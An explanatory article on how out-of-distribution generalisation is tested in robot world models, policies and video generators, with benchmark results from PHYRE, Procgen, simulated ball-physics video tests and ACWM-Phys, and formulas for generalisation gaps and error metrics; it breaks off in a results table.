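# Out-of-distribution generalisation in learned world models and robots: how it is tested with unseen objects, scenes and rules

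## What counts as unseen, and how a generalisation gap is calculated

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep working in conditions that its training data did not contain. In robotics, the term applies to both world models and policies. A *world model* predicts how an environment will change, usually given an action, and a *policy* chooses the next action. Both learn from recorded experience, which never covers everything a robot may meet, so researchers deliberately create unfamiliar conditions and compare scores there with scores in familiar ones. The difference is the *generalisation gap*. Its size depends considerably on what the evaluators held out of training and how they calculate the gap.

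### Predicting and choosing

Suppose a robot arm has learned to push a block across a table to a marked spot. Researchers often use a simulated version of this task, called Push-T, with a T-shaped block. The robot was trained on a few thousand recorded pushes, each with camera images and the arm's movements.

A policy trained on these recordings takes the current image and outputs the next movement. Many recent policies also take a written instruction, such as "push the block to the left corner". These are called *vision-language-action models*, or VLAs.

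A world model trained on the same recordings takes an image and a proposed movement and predicts what the camera will see next, either as a picture or as a compressed numerical description of one. In *From Generation to Simulation*, a survey of 200 works on the subject, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) write this as a mapping $T: S \times A \to \Pi(S)$, from a current state and an action to a probability distribution over future states. Because the action is an input, a world model is "not itself a policy", in the words of Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), whose paper *stable-worldmodel* introduces a software platform for testing such models.

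To act with a world model, the robot needs a planner as well. A common planning loop goes like this:

1. The planner takes an image of the current scene and an image of the goal.
2. It draws many candidate sequences of movements at random.
3. The world model predicts, step by step, where each sequence would lead. Such a run of predicted steps is a *rollout*; the word also covers a run of steps that the robot really executes.
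4. The planner scores each rollout by how close its end comes to the goal, keeps the best, draws new candidates similar to them, and repeats this a few times.
5. The robot executes the first movement of the winning sequence, takes a new image, and the loop starts again.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports this procedure on a real arm. The score is $\|P(\hat a_{1:T}; s_k, z_k) - z_g\|_1$, the sum of the absolute differences between the model's predicted description of the scene after $T$ movements and the description of the goal image. The action-conditioned part of the model learned from about 62 hours of robot video. The researchers then ran it in two laboratories that do not appear in that video, and the gripper came within 4 centimetres of its goal in simple reaching tests. They also capped each planned movement at roughly 13 centimetres, because larger movements were rare in the training data.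 Without such limits, a planner can choose actions that lead to unfamiliar conditions even when the scene itself has not been changed.

Predicting the future and choosing movements are no longer always separate, because some newer robot policies, known as *world-action models*, do both in one system.

### Four kinds of test

The *training distribution* is the mixture of conditions in the recordings, including how often each one occurs. Its *support* is the set of values, or combinations of values, that occur at all. Suppose operators recorded themselves pushing blocks of 100 to 500 grams at 5 to 20 centimetres a second, all on one wooden table, but out of caution never pushed a block above 300 grams faster than 10 centimetres a second.

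An evaluator could test the robot with *new samples from the same range* as the recordings, for instance a 237-gram block at 11 centimetres a second. No recording has exactly these values, but many have similar ones. This *in-distribution* (ID) test mainly shows whether the system has done more than memorise the recordings.

A 450-gram block moving at 18 centimetres a second is a *new combination*, because the recordings include that weight and that speed but never the two together. Succeeding on such a case is called *combinatorial generalisation*.

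A 900-gram block has a *value outside the range*, and the robot must *extrapolate* to handle it.

Finally, the evaluator could oil the table so that the same push sends the same block twice as far. This is a *rule change*. Unlike with the heavier block, every state and action may be familiar while the result is new. If the oil does not show on camera, the robot can discover the change only by pushing the block.

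In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) write $C^{tr}$ for the combinations of states and actions that occur in training, and $C^{\times}$ for every combination that can be built from values that each occur somewhere in training. New samples from the same range lie inside $C^{tr}$, new combinations lie inside $C^{\times}$ but outside $C^{tr}$, and values outside the range lie outside $C^{\times}$. These sets do not capture a rule change, which alters the mapping $T$ and may leave the inputs unchanged. The number of new combinations is usually very large. Ten properties with five familiar values each give almost ten million combinations, and a few thousand recordings cannot cover them all.

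In the wide sense, *out-of-distribution* (OOD) means everything except new samples from the training range. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) mostly uses the term more narrowly, for values outside the training range, and places new combinations between in-distribution and OOD. Two papers can therefore report opposite OOD results without contradicting each other.

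The line between an unfamiliar value and a changed rule is also less firm than the block example suggests. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with friction and gravity. (Reinforcement learning is training by trial, error and reward.) In training, friction and gravity each vary between 0.5 and 1, but only one at a time, with the other held at 1. A test with both at 0.5 is then a new combination, and a test with friction at 0.2 is outside the range. Friction and gravity are part of the physical rules, but here they are numbers on a scale, like weight or speed. Whether a change in one of them counts as an unfamiliar value or a changed rule depends on whether it varied in training. For a robot that has practised on several surfaces, an oiled table has an extreme value of friction, which it has already seen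 vary. If the robot has practised on only one table, friction was constant, and nothing in the data distinguishes its effect from the way blocks always move.

Kirk and colleagues found that few tests changed only the rules. Of the 55 environments for testing generalisation that they counted, 42 varied the starting state and 19 varied the dynamics, but only one varied the dynamics alone. They attributed this to engineering, because rearranging the objects in a simulator is easier than building one with adjustable physics.

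### Where a new object or a new room belongs

Robot papers most often use the phrases "unseen object" and "unseen room", but each phrase covers several kinds of test. A block in a colour that the robot has seen only on other objects is a new combination of familiar properties. A block twice the usual size is outside the training range. A teapot differs from the blocks in shape, balance, grip and appearance all at once, and there is no scale of shape to measure how far it is from a block. Kirk and colleagues separate ordered properties, such as weight, from unordered ones, such as the type of object, and they rank extrapolation to new values of an unordered property as the hardest case. A new object alone does not change the rules, though, because the physics of pushing is the same for a teapot as for a block.

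A new room mostly changes how the scene looks, with different walls, lighting and camera angle, while the block slides as before. The visual change can be enough to make a system that works from images fail. Maes and colleagues recoloured parts of the Push-T scene without changing the physics. With LeWorldModel, a small world model that learns from pixels, the planner succeeded in 50.8% of trials with the original colours, 22% with a recoloured block and 6% with a recoloured canvas. With DINO-WM, a world model built on a fixed, pretrained image encoder, recolouring the block lowered the success rate by only two points, but the rate was just 20% with the original colours.

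Deciding what counts as unseen and calculating a generalisation gap both require knowing what the training data contained, and people rarely know this for a model pretrained on very large collections of video, text or robot recordings.

### Prediction error and success rate

Evaluators can score a world model by its *prediction error*, the distance between what it predicted and what happened. They can also pair it with a planner and measure the *success rate*, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task. A policy that outputs only movements has no predictions to check, so evaluators score it by success rate or some measure of progress.

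The prediction score can get worse while the success rate holds. When a robot has to move its arm across an empty part of the table, many routes lead there, and the planner only has to find one. If the model's predictions are a centimetre or two off, the ranking of the candidate routes may hardly change, and each new camera image corrects the error before it builds up. Nam and colleagues saw success hold despite worse predictions in some tasks without contact between objects. Where the robot had to push or insert something, fewer sequences of movements would work, and the two scores agreed more closely.

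A model can also have a low prediction error and still fail at the task. If a block fills 2% of the image, a model that renders the table and the wall faultlessly but puts the block slightly too far to the left has a low average error, yet the push misses. Compressed descriptions have a related weakness, because two positions may be nearly indistinguishable in them even when the difference matters for the task. Nam and colleagues tested models on TwoRoom, where an agent moves between two rooms through a narrow passage, and gave the agent new goals. Prediction error improved, yet planning success fell for the models that worked from images. It stayed stable for models that received the true positions, which suggests that the image descriptions caused the problem.

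Evaluators usually measure prediction error on recorded actions, but a planner proposes other actions and keeps those with the best predicted outcomes. Some of these actions look good only because the prediction is wrong. Maes and colleagues suspect that something like this explains the 12% success rate of TD-MPC2 when they trained it only on recorded Push-T data. They also compared the prediction errors of successful and failed plans, with 256 trials in each of four increasingly unfamiliar settings. Errors grew as the settings became less familiar, but within each setting the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped, so a low error was a poor guide to whether a given plan would work.

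### How to calculate the gap

Kirk and colleagues define the generalisation gap of a policy as its average reward in the training conditions minus its average reward in the test conditions. With success rates, evaluators often replace the training score with a score on fresh in-distribution tests. The result can take at least three forms:

- the absolute drop, $s_{ID} - s_{OOD}$, in percentage points;
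- the relative drop, $(s_{ID} - s_{OOD}) / s_{ID}$, as a share of the original success rate;
- the ratio of failure rates, $(1 - s_{OOD}) / (1 - s_{ID})$.

In an invented example, System A's success rate falls from 95% on familiar objects to 76% on unfamiliar ones, while System B's falls from 60% to 54%. A loses 19 points, which is 20% of its original success rate, and its failure rate rises from 5% to 24%, or 4.8 times. B loses 6 points, which is 10% of its original success rate, and its failure rate rises from 40% to 46%, or 1.15 times. B generalises better by all three measures, but A is still the better choice for moving unfamiliar objects because it succeeds more often.

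Kirk and colleagues still point out that a system with a small gap may be the safer choice in an untested setting, since its performance is less likely to differ much from the measured figure. But they recommend the gap only as an addition to the test score, because a policy that acts at random will probably have a gap of zero.

The three measures can also conflict, as a test of real policies shows. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen policies in simulation, with and without one sudden change to the scene while the robot was working. The table lists two of these policies alongside the invented systems. Their relative drops and failure ratios are calculated from the published success rates.

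| System | Familiar or unchanged | Unseen or changed | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop | Failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (invented) | 95% | 76% | 19 | 20% | 4.8 |
| B (invented) | 60% | 54% | 6 | 10% | 1.15 |
| MolmoAct2 | 80.3% | 66.9% | 13.4 | 17% | 1.7 |
| SmolVLA | 26.1% | 15.0% | 11.0 | 42% | 1.15 |

SmolVLA has the smallest absolute drop of all fourteen policies and a lower failure ratio than MolmoAct2, but its relative drop is more than twice MolmoAct2's. A policy that fails three times in four to begin with cannot lose many points, and its failure rate cannot grow by a large factor. When the initial success rate is close to 100%, one extra failure can change the failure ratio a lot. If System A's 95% came from twenty attempts, it had only one failure, and a second would have halved the ratio from 4.8 to 2.4.

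Zhang and colleagues could also compare outcomes case by case, because they ran every case with and without the change, using identical actions up to the moment it occurred. MolmoAct2 solved 6,427 of 8,000 cases without the change. With the change, it failed in 1,336 of those cases, or 20.8%, but solved 264 that it had previously failed. These new successes offset some of the losses, so the net drop of 13.4 points understates how many successes were lost. SmolVLA failed in 56.1% of the cases it had solved without the change.

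The choice of score matters as much as the formula. *X2Real* (2026), a simulation benchmark for general-purpose robot policies, reports both a success rate and a progress score, which gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. Under unfamiliar conditions, wall-oss-preview's success rate fell from 53.9% to 34.3%, but its progress score fell only from 67.3 to 56.6, because the policy often completed part of a task without finishing it.

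### Two early benchmarks

Two benchmarks from 2019 did much to set the pattern for such tests. *PHYRE* (Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) is a collection of two-dimensional physics puzzles. The player places a ball in the scene, the simulation runs, and the puzzle is solved if, say, the green ball ends up touching the blue wall. The puzzles come from templates, each with 100 variants that differ in details such as the starting positions of the objects. Some tests used new variants of templates from the training set, and others used entirely new templates. All the templates use the same few shapes and the same physics, so a new template is close to a new combination in the sense used in the block example.

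Among learning methods with no further training during the test, the best was a network that predicts whether a placement will work. It solved 81.4% of the one-ball puzzles within ten attempts when their templates had been seen in training, and 34.5% when they had not. Such a gap could arise simply because the unseen puzzles were harder. Bakhtin and colleagues also tested random placements, which solved 7.7% of the puzzles from known templates and 6.8% of those from new ones, so the new templates were about as hard to solve by chance. The network's score on new templates varied by about ten percentage points either way, depending on which templates were held out.

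*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, 16 simple video games with levels generated by an algorithm. An agent trains on a fixed number of levels, normally 500, and is tested on levels drawn from all those the algorithm can produce. This is the mildest of the four kinds of test because the new levels come from the same range as the training levels, yet agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. In some games the gap was small only because the agents played badly on both the training and test levels. A single random number determines everything about a level. This makes levels easy to produce, but Kirk and colleagues object that it prevents researchers from telling which of the many differences between levels caused a failure.

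Later studies have adapted PHYRE for other purposes. *DeepPHY* (2025) uses its one-ball puzzles to test general vision-language models. Because these models do not train on the puzzles, it combines the known and new templates into one set of 1,000 tasks. Kang and colleagues used the PHYRE simulator to generate videos of falling and colliding objects. To be sure which combinations of objects were new to their video-prediction models, they trained the models from scratch.

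## Unseen speeds and sizes: video models tested on simulated mechanics

A ball rolling without friction keeps its speed, whatever that speed is. Anyone who has learned this from watching slow balls can predict what a fast one will do. Kang and colleagues tested whether video models can make such predictions for speeds and sizes outside their training range.

The models are *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a video remains. Each model received the first frames of a simulated clip and had to generate the rest. It needed no actions as input, because the starting frames and the laws of mechanics determine everything that follows.

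### Three kinds of motion

The clips came from Box2D, a simulator of two-dimensional physics, and showed one or two coloured balls on a plain background. There were three scenarios:

- in *uniform motion*, a ball moves horizontally at constant speed;
- in *elastic collision*, two balls of different sizes and speeds meet head-on and bounce apart without losing energy;
- in *parabolic motion*, a ball that is moving sideways falls under gravity.

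All balls had the same density, so a model could infer a ball's mass from its size. Each clip had 32 frames, and the model received the first three, which are enough to work out the ball's speed. For uniform motion, the rule $x_{t+1} = 2x_t - x_{t-1}$ gives the ball's next position, where $x_t$ is its position in frame $t$. The rule holds for a ball of any size at any speed, so a model that had learned it would also predict accurately outside the training range.

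In training, the balls had radii of 0.7 to 1.5 and speeds of 1 to 4, in the simulator's units. The in-distribution test used new values from these ranges. The out-of-distribution test used radii of 0.3 to 0.6 or 1.5 to 2.0, speeds of 0 to 0.8 or 4.5 to 6.0, or both. Kang and colleagues trained models with 22.5 million, 89.5 million and 310 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million clips.

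One component, a separate network that compressed the clips before the diffusion model processed them, had been pretrained on ordinary images and videos. A check with true clips showed that this network hardly affected the motion.

### Recovering speed from pixels

To score a generated clip, a program finds the pixels of each ball's colour and takes their average position as the ball's centre. The change in position from frame to frame gives the velocity. The program skips frames in which a ball is partly out of view and, in collision clips, all frames before the impact. The error of a clip is

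$$e = \frac{1}{N|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t\in T}\left|v_t^i-\hat v_t^i\right|,$$

where $N$ is the number of balls, $T$ is the set of usable frames, $v_t^i$ is the velocity of ball $i$ measured in the generated clip, and $\hat v_t^i$ is its true velocity in the simulator.

Pixels are coarse, so this measurement has a small error even for a perfect video. The error was 0.010 on true clips of uniform motion, which is the baseline for judging a model's score. The 310-million-parameter model, trained on 3 million clips, came close to this baseline on familiar speeds and sizes, with an error of 0.012. On unfamiliar ones its error was 0.427, about 36 times as high. Measurement error doesn't explain the increase, because it was also only 0.010 on true clips with unfamiliar speeds and sizes.

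For comparison, a model that replaced every unfamiliar speed with the nearest one from training would have an error between 0.2 and 1 for the slow balls and between 0.5 and 2 for the fast ones. The average of 0.427 also includes clips in which only the ball's size was unfamiliar, so it does not show how far off the tested model was for the fastest balls.

More data and larger models steadily improved in-distribution scores but had no consistent effect on OOD scores. In uniform motion, the OOD error of the 89.5-million-parameter model was 0.433 with 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. A model with 456 million parameters did no better. Kang and colleagues also gave the model the starting state of a collision, as numbers or as a written description, in addition to the frames. OOD error rose slightly with the numbers and much more with the description.

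The model's accuracy on unseen values depended heavily on where they lay. In one experiment the training speeds ran from 1 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4, leaving a wide gap. Given a ball of medium speed, the model tended to speed it up or slow it down towards the trained values. When Kang and colleagues narrowed the gap without adding clips, the model got most of the missing speeds right. In collisions, too, errors stayed small for unseen pairs of speeds that lay between trained pairs and became large for pairs beyond them. Widening the spread of training values therefore helped, whereas training on a hundred times more clips from the same range had not.

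### New combinations of familiar objects

For the combinatorial test, Kang and colleagues used the simulator from PHYRE, a collection of physics puzzles. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, including jars, bars and standing sticks. There were 70 templates, one for each possible combination of four kinds. They set ten aside for testing and trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, with 100,000 clips per template. Even the six-template training set included every pair of object kinds.

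These scenes contain too many similar shapes for the program to track, so ten people judged whether each generated video obeyed the laws of physics. They rated 100 videos from the held-out templates and 120 from familiar ones. The table gives the share they found implausible.

| Parameters | Training templates | Familiar templates | Held-out templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 3% | 67% |
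| 456 million | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million | 60 | 3% | 24% |

Extending the training set while keeping the model the same size cut the figure from 67% to 10%. Model size also mattered, as the last row shows. Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the variety of combinations rather than merely collect more video. The experiment does not fully separate variety from quantity, since ten times as many templates also meant ten times as many clips. But the model already did well on familiar scenes with six templates, so a general shortage of clips probably did not cause the 67% figure.

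The judges went by first impressions, and a video can look plausible without matching what really happens. In some scenes, a one-pixel difference decides whether a ball fits through a gap, and the model sometimes generated a natural-looking video of the wrong outcome. The implausible videos mostly had more obvious faults, such as a ball that vanished or a rigid bar that broke on contact and then became whole again.

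### Balls that reverse and squares that become balls

Kang and colleagues call the models' behaviour *case-based*, meaning that a model imitates the most similar training examples instead of applying a general rule. They base this on experiments in which the training data made a particular mistake likely.

In one experiment, the training balls moved at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0 and the test balls at 1.0 to 2.5. When all the training balls moved from left to right, the model made the slow balls too fast. When the researchers added mirror images of the training clips, so that balls moved in both directions, some of the slow balls turned round immediately after the three frames the model was given. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had matched these balls to mirrored clips. In velocity, a ball moving right at 1.0 is closer to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5, so the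 resemblance would have to be in the images, where a slow ball hardly moves over three frames.

In another experiment, the model trained only on red balls and blue squares. When given frames of a red square, it kept the colour but turned the square into a ball, and it likewise turned a blue ball into a blue square. This happened in all 1,400 tests.

Kang and colleagues repeated this with every pair of four properties and ranked them in the order colour, size, velocity, shape. When two properties conflicted, the model kept the one ranked higher and altered the other. The order stayed the same when they replaced the compression network with one from CogVideo, another video generator. The preference for size over velocity was slight, however, and appeared mainly at extreme values. The model got most new combinations of those two properties right.

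The order probably reflects how many pixels each change affects. Recolouring a ball alters every pixel in it, while turning it into a square alters only the corners. To test this explanation, Kang and colleagues replaced the square with a ring, which has to be filled in to become a ball, so that changing the shape also altered many pixels. The model then no longer always preserved colour over shape. Given frames of a red ring, a combination missing from its training clips, it sometimes turned the ring into a red ball and sometimes into a blue ring. The order is therefore not fixed and could differ for other shapes.

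A red square, like a held-out PHYRE template, is a new combination of familiar properties, yet the model tested on red squares failed every time. It was trained on two of four combinations, in which colour always predicted shape, while the PHYRE model was trained on up to 60 of 70.

### Do larger, pretrained models behave the same way?

Kang and colleagues conclude that scaling alone is not enough for a video model to discover physical laws. Their experiments support this for models trained only on simulated shapes, over a hundredfold range of data and a twentyfold range of model size. Many current generators have billions of parameters and were trained on vast amounts of internet video. They may have seen objects move at many different speeds, so a ball that is unusually fast for the simulated clips may not be new to them.

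The researchers *fine-tuned* Stable Video Diffusion, an openly available pretrained video generator, by continuing its training on their own clips of uniform motion. Its error was 0.051 on familiar values and 0.908 on unfamiliar ones, both higher than for the 89.5-million-parameter model trained from scratch. They attribute the higher errors to the large difference between internet videos and clips of plain coloured balls.

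Newer models have done better on another problem. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned six pretrained video models on 5,206 clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling that shakes as in an earthquake. The models received the first frame and the ceiling's movement, and had to generate video of the lamp swinging. The training objective did not include the laws of motion.

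A longer pendulum swings more slowly, so the researchers could calculate the length implied by the motion in each generated video. The training lengths ran from 0.81 to 1.51 metres, and the tests included 0.70 and 1.76 metres. A model that imitated the nearest training example would have produced the swing of a 0.81-metre or a 1.51-metre pendulum. For three of the six models (Wan, Hunyuan and Helios), the implied length fell outside the training range on the correct side in every test. For a fourth, Cosmos, it did so in at least 33 of 36. Wan's median error was at most 6.3%, smaller than the 14 to 17% gap between the test lengths and the nearest training lengths.

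Li and colleagues also trained two models from scratch on the same clips. These models had about half of Wan's error on validation clips, but they extrapolated to the new lengths in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests. Someone choosing a model by its error on familiar clips alone would therefore have picked one that generalised worse. When the first frame showed three hanging objects, both models merged them into one in the centre, where the lamp was in every training clip.

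This is good evidence that video models can do more than imitate their nearest training examples, but the test went only slightly outside the training range. The time a pendulum takes to swing grows with the square root of its length, so the new swings were only 7 to 8% faster or slower than any in the fine-tuning clips. In Kang and colleagues' tests, the fastest ball was 50% faster than any in training. The pretraining videos may also have included hanging lamps. None of the six models produced a normal swing before fine-tuning, so pretraining was not enough by itself, but it may explain part of the apparent extrapolation.

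Li and colleagues also found that a model can fail because it lacks information about the starting state. When they released the object from 60 degrees and gave Hunyuan a single frame, the object hung motionless in the air. When they gave it two seconds of video ending in the same position, the object swung, and its swings took longer at larger angles, as a real pendulum's do. Missing information is less likely to explain the failures with the balls, because three frames show both position and speed. Impacts were harder to learn: in a further experiment, a rocking block lost only about a third as much rotation as it should have when it hit the floor.

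### What the internal states contain

A model's output might be wrong even though its computations contain the relevant information. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in three pretrained video generators. They used pairs of clips, one physically possible and the other impossible, for instance because an object changes shape.

A diffusion model normally turns noise into video. The researchers ran this process approximately backwards, from a finished clip to noise, and recorded each layer's activity along the way. They then trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to tell from this activity whether the clip was possible.

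The probe was right about 81% of the time on average with the generator WAN, compared with 71% with a version of V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting missing parts of videos. When the probe received only the compressed video that goes into the generator, it performed at chance (50%), so the diffusion network must have computed the distinction itself.

Esmati and colleagues ran a second test using the falling balls from Kang and colleagues' simulator. A linear formula could recover a ball's initial velocity from a generator's internal activity almost perfectly for two generators and fairly well for WAN, with an $R^2$ of 0.88 (1 would be perfect).

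Esmati and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that video models contain physical information even when their output violates physics. The probes do not quite establish this, because they were applied to benchmark clips. Stronger evidence would be finding the correct continuation of a scene inside a model that then generates the wrong one. Reading a ball's velocity from a complete clip also does not show that the model has a rule for predicting the ball's next position. Esmati and colleagues caution that a successful probe does not mean that the model explicitly represents physical laws. In their experiments, the layers where the probe worked best were not the ones where added noise most reduced the plausibility of the generated videos, as measured by the probe.

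They cite Kang and colleagues and *SemanticMoments* by Huberman, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) for the claim that larger video models still fail to extrapolate mechanics. The second citation is a poor fit because *SemanticMoments* is about searching for videos with similar motion and does not test how video generators change with scale. Its main finding is that existing methods tend to return clips that look alike instead of clips that move alike, which is similar to the square keeping its colour but losing its shape.

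### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) give a trained model a new task and observe how it generalises from a few examples, which avoids the difficulties of reading its internal activity. They call this an *inductive bias probe*. A learning system's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some patterns over others when several fit the data.

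Their main example is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 109 million parameters. It learned to predict the positions of planets from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems from the same range were excellent, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. According to Newton's laws, the future of an orbit depends only on its current *state*: the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The probe tests whether the model relies on this state:

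1. The researchers create 100 small datasets. Each pairs 100 orbits with numbers calculated from their states by a randomly chosen formula.
2. They fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset $D$ and let this copy, $\hat m_D$, predict the numbers for new orbits.
3. For two orbits $x_i$ and $x_j$, they calculate $\hat I(x_i,x_j) = -\mathbb{E}_D\left[(\hat m_D(x_i)-\hat m_D(x_j))^2\right]$. The value is close to zero if the copies give both orbits nearly the same number, and strongly negative if they do not.
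4. They compare the result with that of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true states.

The transformer often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states, which suggests that it did not rely on the state.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The predictions were poor. When the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fit them, it returned a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not include distance. Such a program always returns some formula, so this one isn't evidence of a rule inside the model, but it does show that the predictions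 followed no simple law. With the oracle's predictions, the same procedure found Newton's law all five times.

The solar systems were of a familiar kind, so these orbits were not out of distribution in the way the fast balls were. The model failed because the question was new. Still, the result shows that a model can predict familiar data almost perfectly without having a usable law of gravity.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to particular design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, like a word. Their model began training with no information that neighbouring bins are close together in space, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and they kept small errors from building up by adding noise to the past positions during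 training.

The remaining difference came from how many past positions the model could use. With 100, it encoded the shape of the whole ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two, it encoded the force almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.999$). For small time steps $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately $2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a\,\Delta t^2$, which is the rule for uniform motion with an acceleration $\vec a$ added. A model given only two positions therefore has to compute the acceleration, and with it the force, while a model given a long stretch of the orbit can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Fitting the ellipse gave more accurate predictions because it was less sensitive to noise.

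Kang and colleagues' video models process all frames of a clip together, so they too can match whole trajectories. Restricting them to the most recent frames might lead them to learn a rule that works at any speed. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based model would cope better with situations outside its training data. Their evidence that the model encodes the force comes from a linear probe, which is a weaker test than having the model use the force in a new task.

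## More cubes, larger cloths, longer ropes: predicting the effects of a robot's actions

In Kang and colleagues' clips, nothing interfered with the balls, so the first frames determined the rest. A robot's actions change what happens next, so a world model that helps it plan has to predict different futures for different actions from the same starting image. *ACWM-Phys* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such *action-conditioned* video models still predict correctly when the scene has more cubes, a larger cloth or a longer rope than in training.

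### Eight tasks and eight shifts

The benchmark has eight simulated environments, two for each of four types of physics: rigid bodies, deformable objects, particles and kinematics (here, the motion of jointed arms). It contains more than 15,000 trajectories, each pairing a video with the actions that produced it. Most environments have 1,987 trajectories for training and 100 each for the in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests.

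| Environment | Task | Training | OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push Cube | A disc pushes cubes across a table | Up to three cubes, central area | Four or more cubes, or positions near the edges |
| Stack Cube | An arm puts a red cube on a green one | Some placement directions | Held-out directions |
| Push Rope | A pole pushes a rope | 2.0 to 2.8 metres long | 3.1 metres long |
| Cloth Move | Two arms drag a cloth over a sphere | A range of cloth sizes | Other sizes and starting arrangements |
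| Push Sand | A board pushes sand | Up to 73,000 particles | About 145,000 particles |
| Pour Water | An arm tilts a cup of water | 20 to 32 layers of water | 14 or 48 layers |
| Robot Arm | A seven-jointed arm reaches for targets | A limited area | A larger area |
| Reacher | A two-link arm reaches for targets | Central targets | Targets in the corners |

The rope, cloth, sand and water tests change a quantity, and part of the Push Cube test changes the number of objects. Stack Cube, Robot Arm and Reacher only change positions. No test introduces an unfamiliar kind of object or a new physical rule, although a longer rope also bends differently.

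Two of the shifts are less clear than they appear in the table. The Push Sand test uses new random layouts according to the paper's appendix, but more particles according to its main text and the *ACWM-Phys* project page. The appendix also treats four or more cubes as a separate, harder variant of Push Cube, so it is unclear how many of the 100 test clips include extra cubes.

Xue and colleagues tested their own baseline, ACWM-DiT, a diffusion model with about 200 million parameters. It receives the first frame and the whole sequence of actions and generates the remaining frames. They trained a separate copy from scratch for each environment, but used a pretrained network to compress the video.

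### Four ways to compare two videos

The simulator supplies the true video for every sequence of actions. Let $o_{t,c,h,w}$ be the true value of colour channel $c$ at pixel $(h,w)$ in frame $t$, and $\hat o_{t,c,h,w}$ the predicted value. The *mean squared error* over all $N$ values is

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t,c,h,w}(\hat o_{t,c,h,w}-o_{t,c,h,w})^2.$$

The *peak signal-to-noise ratio*, or PSNR, puts this error on a logarithmic scale where higher is better. For values between 0 and 1 it is $-10\log_{10}\text{MSE}$, in decibels, and a drop of 3 decibels means the error has doubled. The published PSNR figures follow from the MSE figures, so they add no information.

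*Structural similarity*, or SSIM, compares small patches $x$ and $y$ of the two images by their brightness, contrast and pattern:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a patch's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ is its variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance of the two patches. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ keep the fraction stable. The score for an image is the average over its patches, and identical images score 1.

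Most of each picture stands still, so a model can do well on these metrics largely by copying the background. Xue and colleagues therefore added a *masked error*, which concentrates on the pixels that move. It first measures how far each pixel departs from its value in the first frame of the true video, and then uses this as a weight:

$$m_{h,w}=\max_{t,c}|o_{t,c,h,w}-o_{1,c,h,w}|,\qquad w_{h,w}=0.01+m_{h,w},$$

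$$\text{M-MSE}=\frac{\sum_{t,c,h,w} w_{h,w}(\hat o_{t,c,h,w}-o_{t,c,h,w})^2}{\sum_{t,c,h,w} w_{h,w}}.$$

This formula gives every pixel some weight, although the main text describes a metric that counts only moving pixels. A pixel that changes from black to white has 101 times the weight of one that never changes.

Unlike Kang and colleagues' velocity error, these metrics are not computed from the objects' positions. Once a predicted rope no longer overlaps the true one, the squared error is about the same however far apart they are.

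### What the averages hide

The table shows the results for familiar and unfamiliar conditions, with both errors multiplied by 1,000. The last column is the out-of-distribution masked error divided by the in-distribution masked error.

| Environment | MSE, ID → OOD | SSIM, ID → OOD | Masked error, ID → OOD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push Cube | 2.92 → 2.95 | 0.955 → 0.954 | 11.43 → 7.47 | 0.7 |
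| Stack Cube | 5.52 → 7.00 | 0.889 → 0.872 | 10.93 → 13.40 | 1.2 |
| Push Rope | 0.21 → 0.33 | 0.988 → 0.985 | 2.61 → 12.86 | 4.9 |
| Cloth Move | 10.67 → 23.82 | 0.920 → 0.864 | 63.68 → 93.67 | 1.5 |
| Push Sand | 0.52 → 1.53 | 0.975 → 0.941 | 6.22 → 15.54 | 2.5 |
| Pour Water | 2.63 → 3.49 | 0.911 → 0.874 | 11.81 → 14.21 | 1.2 |
| Robot Arm | 1.43 → 6.56 | 0.969 → 0.902 | 13.45 → 53.80 | 4.0 |
| Reacher | 0.26 → 0.27 | 0.992 → 0.992 | 5.63 → 8.89 | 1.6 |

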